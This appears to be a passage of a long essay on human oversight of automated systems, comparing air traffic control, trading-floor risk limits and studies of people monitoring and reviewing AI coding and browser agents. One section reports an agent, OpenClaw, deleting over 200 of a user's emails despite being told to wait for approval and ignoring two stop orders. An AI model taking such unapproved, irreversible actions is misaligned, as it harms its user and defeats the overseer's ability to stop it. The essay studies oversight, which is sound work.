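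The agreement to keep clear by eye had also moved the controller from managing the two aircraft towards monitoring them, a change that weakened conflict detection in Metzger and Parasuraman's simulator study. The conflict then developed slowly and in the dark. Wilson (2026), presenting the NTSB's air traffic control findings in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that such gradual change delays recognition.

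Two other people in the tower could have stepped in. When the alert sounded, the assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, over two of them in that role, and did not remember the alert. The NTSB inferred that he was probably less alert by then, citing a simulation in which people took longer to detect two aircraft on a collision course after 90 minutes on the task. Rules on breaks covered controllers but not their supervisors. Adding monitors helps less if they are all busy or tired at the same time.

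One way to improve the odds is to give pilots more time. The jet's warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, without saying where to look. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer kind of system would have given the other aircraft's direction, height and distance 59 seconds before the collision. Another way is to give pilots fewer steps to complete. If the system tells them directly to climb or descend, they don't first have to find the other aircraft and work out which way it is going. The jet's system can give these instructions, but its designers blocked them below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alerts. In simulations of a newer version that gave them down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

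### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to shift from approving actions one by one to monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch actively and step in when something goes wrong.

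The figures are good evidence against the idea that experienced users start the agent and never look at it again, but much weaker evidence that they watch it more closely. Someone who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, while someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt it. Suppose that, whatever their experience, people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions and 21% when they don't. If sessions contain similar numbers of turns, the overall interruption rate is 5% when 20% of sessions run without approval and 9% when 40% do. The whole increase could then come from more sessions running without approval, even if nobody watched more carefully than before.

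The people also differ, and Anthropic acknowledges that those who reach 750 sessions may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may just reflect people finding the setting they preferred. Auto mode has since become the default on several plans, so new users now start from a different setting.

Users' reasons for interrupting agents help explain what this monitoring is for. An AI model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Preventing damage is not among these common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. A person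 can also notice that an agent is stuck without following its work, and developers report that they rarely watch agents live.

Like an approval rate, an interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions a person caught. More interruptions need not mean better oversight, because people may also interrupt more when the agent fails more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The usage data therefore show a different kind of oversight, but not whether it is better. To find out, researchers would have to plant bad actions in running sessions and record how many users interrupted before the harm was done.

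Sometimes the agent stops on its own to ask for clarification, so the person doesn't have to notice the problem. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the model is uncertain, but an agent that is confident in a mistaken reading of its instructions is unlikely to ask.

Live monitoring may also suit software better than other work. Developers can test and review code before release, so an experienced user may let the agent run, expecting those checks to catch most mistakes. When an agent handles someone's email, there may be no later check.

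### A stop order that did not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an agent had deleted much of her inbox. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer in her home and took instructions by chat message. She had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). When she connected her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

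Yue saw the deletions as they happened and understood them at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but the deletions continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer, "like I was defusing a bomb", and shut down the programs there.

Nearly all of the delay came in the last part of the budget. A stop order sent as a chat message works only if the model reads it and complies, whereas shutting down the program works regardless. The reports do not give the speed of the deletions, but at two per second, 120 emails would have been deleted during a minute spent getting to the computer. The helicopter crew's blocked radio had a similar effect, since the controller spoke with 17 seconds left but the crew never received the key words.

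The agent probably lost the original instruction rather than deciding to disobey it. When a session exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software compresses the earlier part. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's suspicion that her large inbox triggered this compression. That would also explain why weeks of success on a small inbox did not predict how the agent would behave on the large one. This explanation rests on her own account, and she was still unsure whether leftover instructions to "be proactive" had contributed.

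Yue thought she had arranged live approval, with the agent waiting for her answer before each deletion. But the only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, and once that failed she was a live monitor with seconds to react. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not an enforced limit. If the software had required her permission for each deletion, the first one would have waited no matter how much of the conversation the model had lost.

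## How trading floors divide checks between before, during and after

Trading firms face a danger similar to Yue's, since a program acting on a mistaken instruction can send thousands of orders before anyone notices. Regulators therefore require limits enforced by software, along with human checks while orders run and after trades are complete. Official investigations of two expensive failures give times and sums for each check, so readers can see which ones worked.

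### One order, four layers of checks

Suppose a trader at a bank wants to sell $58 million of shares in 349 companies. Selling them all at once would push prices down, so a program splits the sale into small pieces and sends them to stock exchanges over the day.

Before any part of an order leaves the bank, software compares the order with preset limits. The software cancels any order that exceeds a hard block, and the trader can't override the cancellation. A soft block usually has a lower limit and produces a warning that the trader can override. Once trading starts, other software suspends orders that are executing unusually, and staff watch for alerts. Later, compliance staff investigate completed trades that look like market manipulation.

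| Layer | Who or what judges | Time to judge | What the firm can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Software, using a preset limit | A fraction of a second | Everything |
| Soft block | The trader | No fixed deadline | Everything |
| Real-time monitoring | Software, the trader and independent staff | Seconds to minutes | Only the part not yet sold |
| Surveillance | Software, then compliance staff | Usually from the next day | None of the trades |

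A soft block is a form of live approval, real-time monitoring is live monitoring, and surveillance is an audit. A hard block needs no human judgment at the time, because people made the decision when they set the limit. After a sale goes through, the bank can buy the shares back, but only at the market price at that time.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm tried to sell $58 million of shares. The firm sold $1.4 billion instead and lost $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of UK banks, later fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

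According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), at 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the dollar-value box. Each unit of the share index cost about $7,700, so the order came to about $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows an order's value. But a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

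At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the others soft blocks. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom and gave no total because of the missing data. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

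| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Software suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No automatic check stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic checks therefore stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value, while the people monitoring it stopped none. Within seconds of the orders reaching the execution system, 284 alerts about their size appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that usually watched this screen was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that mainly served outside clients. As share prices fell, the desk's staff phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why, but did not connect the fall with the alerts in their own system.

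A second team was also monitoring, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader had the opposite problem, because the pop-up showed far too many warnings to read. The second team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when they opened a risk display expecting a positive position of $1.075 billion and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing fast. They cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Selling had lasted almost 14 minutes, at an average of about $100 million a minute. At that rate, a monitor who cancelled the order two minutes after the first alerts would have limited the sales to about $200 million. That might still have been too late to protect the market, since one index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

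All three layers of live checks failed, but the lack of a hard block mattered most. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of an order since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such limit. The FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added the limit in London 11 days after the incident.

Neither pop-up had a deadline, so more time would probably not have helped the trader. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes, but a glance was enough to read the second pop-up, which showed a total about 3,400 times what the trader intended to sell. Eleven minutes later, the trader recognized from a single display that something was wrong. By then they were comparing a figure with a definite expectation, rather than clicking through a step to finish a task. The position was also growing as they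 watched, which made it harder to overlook.

Traders may also have been in the habit of dismissing warnings. In November 2020, a trader on Citigroup's Delta One desk, the kind of desk involved in 2022, closed another pop-up that warned of a real problem. The trader explained that such pop-ups were frequent. An internal audit that year found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. This makes alert fatigue plausible in 2022, but neither regulator measured how often traders overrode warnings that deserved attention.

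The order of alerts can matter when people have a deadline. In an earlier incident, in May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert about the rejected sale until after the closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence.

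### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

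Knight had a warning before any money was at risk. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized the firm.

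When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. Over about 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second.

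Technicians then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight therefore had no hard limit at the last point before orders reached the market, and the staff monitoring trades live had no clear instruction to stop trading. Whether more time would have helped depends on the stage. Before the opening, staff had plenty of time, and someone assigned to read the emails might have found the missed server. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the messages in its monitoring. This is easier to see in hindsight, but 97 similar emails before the market opened were still a strong reason to investigate.

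After the opening, the staff needed time to diagnose the fault, but taking that time while the system kept trading was ruinous. At the average rate of loss, another ten minutes would have cost about $100 million. Disconnecting the system first would have delayed customers' legitimate orders, but it would have let the technicians test an explanation without adding to the losses. The staff needed to understand much less about the fault to decide to stop the system than to decide how to repair it.

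### What the rules fix in advance

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of bounds. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight's tool for displaying positions after trades did not satisfy the rule, because it could not prevent an order from entering the market.

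The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed technical standards for algorithmic trading, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. Firms must automatically block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes and limit the number of messages they send. If a strategy repeats itself a set number of times, the software must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm can submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after risk management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorized it, so a trader who made a mistake can't approve the order alone.

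While orders are under way, the regulation requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge and a risk control function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must also be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

The regulation sets no comparable deadline for the human response, which must come "as soon as possible". At Citigroup, the human response was the weak point. Alerts about large orders appeared within seconds, so faster alerts would have saved almost no time, but the second monitoring team did not send its email until about 35 minutes after the order entered the system.

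Regulators have since focused on how firms apply these rules. After the 2022 crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined the checks firms run on orders before sending them to the market. They found that most firms had such checks but ran them in different ways, and not always robustly. The resulting non-binding guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), says that a limit is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order.

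ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. It suggests making traders take an active step to override one, such as re-entering the order's details. This might have exposed the Citigroup mistake if the trader had to type the intended dollar value, but typing 58 million into the quantity box again would have repeated it. ESMA also advises that a burst of soft warnings should alert monitoring staff. At Citigroup, one click overrode more than 600 of them, which would have been an obvious reason for someone else to check the order.

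The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate checks before orders reached the market. Many enforced them on the server that sends out the firm's orders, where Knight had lacked protection. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked.

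When responsibility is unclear, hard limits can weaken without anyone noticing. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup began allowing a 15% price change before suspending an order, up from 5%. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the 2022 incident. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on order value about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval.

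Software faults can also remove a limit. In May 2021, a bug at Citigroup disabled a check for duplicate orders, and an algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The firm's own monitors received no alert because the alert depended on the disabled check. An exchange, which could see the orders arriving without relying on the broken software, noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders by 2:45. At 600 orders a second, the algorithm would have sent about 650,000 of its roughly one million orders in those 18 minutes.

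### False alarms after the trade

An earlier check can block an order that is far too large, but signs of market manipulation may appear only when an investigator compares many orders and trades afterward. Under the European Commission's regulation, surveillance software must be able to replay past orders and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people have to do part of the work. Firms must also review each year how well the system limits false alarms and missed cases.

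There is little evidence on how many of these alerts are false. The FCA's 2025 review doesn't give a share, but it found that at some firms a few employees handled a large volume of alerts. At firms without formal procedures, alerts often took longer to investigate and close. A false alarm at this stage takes up an investigator's time but doesn't hold up a trade, so firms can tolerate more false alarms here than in the pop-ups traders see. The heavy workload may still lead investigators to dismiss real cases too quickly.

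Some firms test for this by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts. The method is sound, but a small sample can miss many mistakes. If a firm rechecks 100 closed alerts and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence only that investigators wrongly closed no more than about 3% of the rest, which could be up to 150 real cases among 5,000 alerts. Rechecking also can't find misconduct that never produced an alert. In 2022, the FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £12.6 million for significant gaps in its surveillance. A firm with such gaps could have few false alarms simply because it doesn't monitor some of its trading.

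Investigations can also be too narrow to prevent the next failure. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, although it had months to do so before the August 2012 failure. The SEC later criticized Knight for responding only to the exact problem that had occurred.

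### What hard limits leave to people

A hard limit lets people decide in advance, under less pressure, how large an order can be. The people who choose a $4 billion limit can study past trades and consult colleagues, and software can then apply their decision faster than anyone could react. But the limit has to be high enough to allow legitimate orders, so some mistakes will pass. If the Citigroup trader had entered an order 50 times too large, it would have come to $2.9 billion, which is below the New York limit. People still have to catch mistakes of that size, stop trading when something unexpected happens, and find out afterward why the checks failed.

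Hard limits suit trading unusually well because an order has a price and a size. Some actions by AI agents can be limited in the same way, for example by capping how much an agent spends or how many files it deletes. A numerical limit is much less useful when an agent emails one confidential file to the wrong person, because the size and number of its actions are normal.

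## Reviewing an agent's finished work

People have to find the mistakes that numerical limits miss. In experiments so far, people reviewing finished work have missed roughly half of the errors, often while feeling confident. Yet this seems to be the best time to look for mistakes, because the reviewer can see the whole result, no command is about to run, and the agent isn't waiting for an answer. If haste and missing context are the main reasons people approve bad actions, they should judge finished work much better than live actions.

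### Finding the mistake in a finished answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of the browser agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work using the ordinary record of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. On a task to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, only one of nine attempts went wrong.

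Some participants noticed an error in the aquarium task but didn't fix it, so the result doesn't mean that people missed ten errors out of 12. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realized this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about residency, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

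In another study, participants judged finished answers using three experimental summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to recognize. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a plan can be sensible even if the agent carried out one of its steps badly.

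The last study tested a redesigned record that combined the checklist with links to the agent's steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary record for four answers and the redesigned one for the other four. A timer turned red after five minutes, but participants could keep working.

| | Ordinary record | Redesigned record | g (95% confidence interval) |
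|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The last column gives Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. For time, the difference is −41 seconds and s is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67. The correction brings this to −0.65. Dividing by s lets readers compare a change in seconds with a change on a confidence scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

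The intervals are wide because the study was small. An experiment in which 12 people try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. The redesigned record could have made people noticeably less accurate or much more accurate, and the saving in time could be due to chance. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and this is one of many effects that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues calculated, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

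The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary record and the same number with the redesigned one. The effect sizes don't show that the entire gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which fell from two to none. With the usual correction for small counts, those two judgments alone would raise d' from about 1.4 to 2.2, which is a large improvement.

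Twelve people are enough to show that people often miss errors in finished work. Across both versions, participants caught 54% of the wrong answers, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, even though they had unrestricted use of a web browser and could have looked up the answers themselves. Judgments took less than four minutes on average with either version, so participants usually decided before the timer turned red.

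People may do better when they compare an agent's record with its output instead of reading each separately. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of 20 people, those who checked only the output judged the agent's work correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. They often confirmed that the expected files were present without checking their contents. Those who looked at both the output and the agent's workflow without comparing them succeeded in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who used a workflow display to cross-check the output succeeded in 11 of 13. Participants chose their own methods, so those who cross-checked may simply have been more careful. But the result fits the errors in Magentic-UI's work, since a record can look reasonable until someone compares a step with what it produced.

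### Checking the work without finding the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed reviewers closely to see where their checks went wrong. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two it made a visible error that caused an automatic check to fail, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it left a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

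Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking how sure they were would have done little to show which defects they had missed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than accept the passing check, such as running the code or questioning the agent. But many of these extra checks could not have exposed the fault. One task was to add up gym members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to "check the code" would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should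 be zero.

| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. They missed defects most often because of what they chose to check. Once they had evidence that exposed a defect, they recognized it in 30 of 35 cases. The amount of checking a reviewer does is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Someone who runs the code once with a refund may learn more than someone who runs it five times with ordinary inputs.

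The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the code wrongly merged gym classes when one started at the exact moment the previous one ended, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed that, even though they spent longer on the gym task (an average of 8.7 minutes) than on the refund task (6.1 minutes).

Within tasks, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognized a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This difference can't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed the defect, because the longer time includes repairing the code, and people who suspect a problem naturally stay longer.

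After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the remaining tasks, up from 28% before. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they recognized more of the defects. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, but they also had more practice by then, and one participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. Developers rarely get such prompt feedback on what they have missed.

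A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this evidence is weak.

Skill seems to matter too, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study doesn't report how often participants rejected or damaged correct code, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate or d'.

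### What developers check in practice

The automatic check in Dissanayake and colleagues' study resembles the tests that developers rely on at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The developers talked about reviewing an agent's finished work more than any other way of overseeing it. Some were very thorough, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues on a larger system needed to know exactly what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

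Most developers used shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, which is risky for the same reason as trusting a reasonable-looking flowchart. Some skimmed the output for anything odd, and others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers also tended to trust the agent most with the things they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

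Developers take these shortcuts because they find it slow to read code they didn't write, and agents produce a lot of it. Each fix also restarts the review, because the agent may change other parts of the code while making it. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and needs three rounds of fixes, reading all of it at the start and after each round takes 80 minutes. A developer who reads only the latest fix saves most of that time but may miss a new error elsewhere.

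People could review an agent's tests instead of its code if they can judge tests more reliably. One developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code if a person could guarantee that the tests captured what the software should do. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a statement that the computer checks automatically, such as "the returned list is sorted". The study showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with AI-written assertions, half of which were wrong. The programmers judged whether each assertion described its function correctly.

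The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognized only 49% of the wrong ones, a d' of about 0.6, the same as careless Ben's in the example at the start. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall, and poor comments made people more confident than no comments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these assertions, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But a developer who relies on tests still has to recognize wrong assertions, and these programmers missed about half of them even for functions a few lines long.

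### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show whether people review less carefully after months of working with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in public GitHub projects from January to July 2025. It analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

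The share of reviews that approved the pull request rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only leave comments, and one pull request can receive several reviews, so a pull request that one review did not approve was not necessarily rejected. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' histories to 0.79 in the last tenth.

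The approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, the rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Agents' pull requests hardly changed in size, so simpler changes probably don't explain the rise.

Reviews also came later, with the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That interval includes time when nobody was reading, so the increase doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have built up a backlog. If so, they were under time pressure even without a deadline, because other pull requests were waiting.

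These 400 people are an unusual group. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the same dataset and found no recorded review for 61% of them. A human reviewer took part in only 16%. Someone may still have read the others, because a developer can read a change and merge it without leaving a review. The 16% figure is also low partly because of which projects use agents most. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

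### Habituation or better code

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation for their results. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, as one would expect if they had stopped looking closely.

The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it appears, because approvals usually need fewer comments than requests for changes. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' histories, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews. If approvals had no comments on the code and other reviews averaged 1.4, that rise alone would cut the overall average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, which is almost the entire decline. Reviewers who examined the code as carefully as before but found less to correct would produce much the same pattern.

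The code agents wrote may well have improved during those seven months, since the agents' developers released updates. Yu and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating the effects of experience and calendar date separately. Approval rose with the number of pull requests a person had reviewed, while the date made little difference. But each reviewer's count rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate when a reviewer has done as few as ten reviews. Experience can also improve the code, because developers who assign work to an agent learn which tasks it handles well and how to describe them.

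Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the wording of comments by the same 400 reviewers. Approval rose as before, but the comments remained just as varied, technical and constructive, although the researchers had expected them to become vaguer and more repetitive. The comments averaged 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. Each reviewer's style drifted over time, but in no common direction.

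This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers treated reviewing as a formality, because a reviewer who stops reading closely may leave no comment on the code they skim and still write a good one when they notice something. The study also shares its data and lead researcher with the earlier one, so the repeated finding about approval isn't independent confirmation.

The later history of accepted code should be more informative, but the results are mixed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used the same collection and looked for later changes that fixed a fault in an accepted pull request. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' pull requests received such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

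In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) instead measured how often developers reverted, or undid, a change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Three other agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan identified reverts from messages attached to later changes in the same file, so some of these reverts may have undone other people's work. Neither study shows whether agents' code got better over the seven months.

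A more direct test would compare how often the changes the same people approved early and late were faulty. Suppose 10% of pull requests are faulty and a reviewer approves all the good ones. If the reviewer catches half of the faulty ones, 5.3% of the approved changes will be faulty. If habituation cuts the catch rate to 20%, the share will rise to 8.2%. If the code has improved and the reviewer is equally careful, the share will fall. Detecting that rise would take about 1,200 approvals in each period, and the 400 reviewers gave more than that in both halves of their histories. Until someone links those approvals to later faults, the rise in approval is a reason to check for habituation but doesn't establish it.

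### What delay can fix

People reviewing finished work caught a much larger share of errors than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. But reviewing the work afterward may have had little to do with the difference, because the experiments made errors unusually common.

| What people judged | Share with errors | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answers, ordinary record (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 50% | 54% | 8% |
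| Code that passed its check (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 50% | 39% | Not reported |
| Assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) | 50% | 49% | 26% |

Participants in all three experiments also knew that judging or completing the work correctly was their main job. Yan's participants had similar advantages and caught 60% of overreach while approving actions live. But a silent defect in code is probably harder to recognize than a clearly dangerous command, which would make later review look worse than it is. None of these studies showed the same error to some people before the action and to others afterward, so they can't measure how much delay itself improves judgment.

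Finished work has a clear advantage for reviewers because they can try it out. The people who exposed the refund error did so by testing a charge and an equal refund, which was possible only because the code already existed. Someone approving the same edit beforehand would have had to find the error by reading. Reviewers of finished work can also compare an early step with the final result, as the most successful participants in *From Review to Reuse* did.

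But waiting longer does not help the reviewer choose the right test. Most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were willing to check further, though many chose checks that could not have revealed the defect. Repeating those checks would have made the code look more trustworthy without adding any evidence. As in the drift-diffusion model, extra time helps only if it brings informative evidence.

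Some errors also don't show up in the record of an agent's work. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study could check whether a fact matched the page the agent had cited, but several wondered whether the agent had overlooked a better source. Reviewers can't find this out from the agent's steps, so they have to search for other sources themselves, which repeats part of the work they had given the agent.

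## What later review gains and what hindsight distorts

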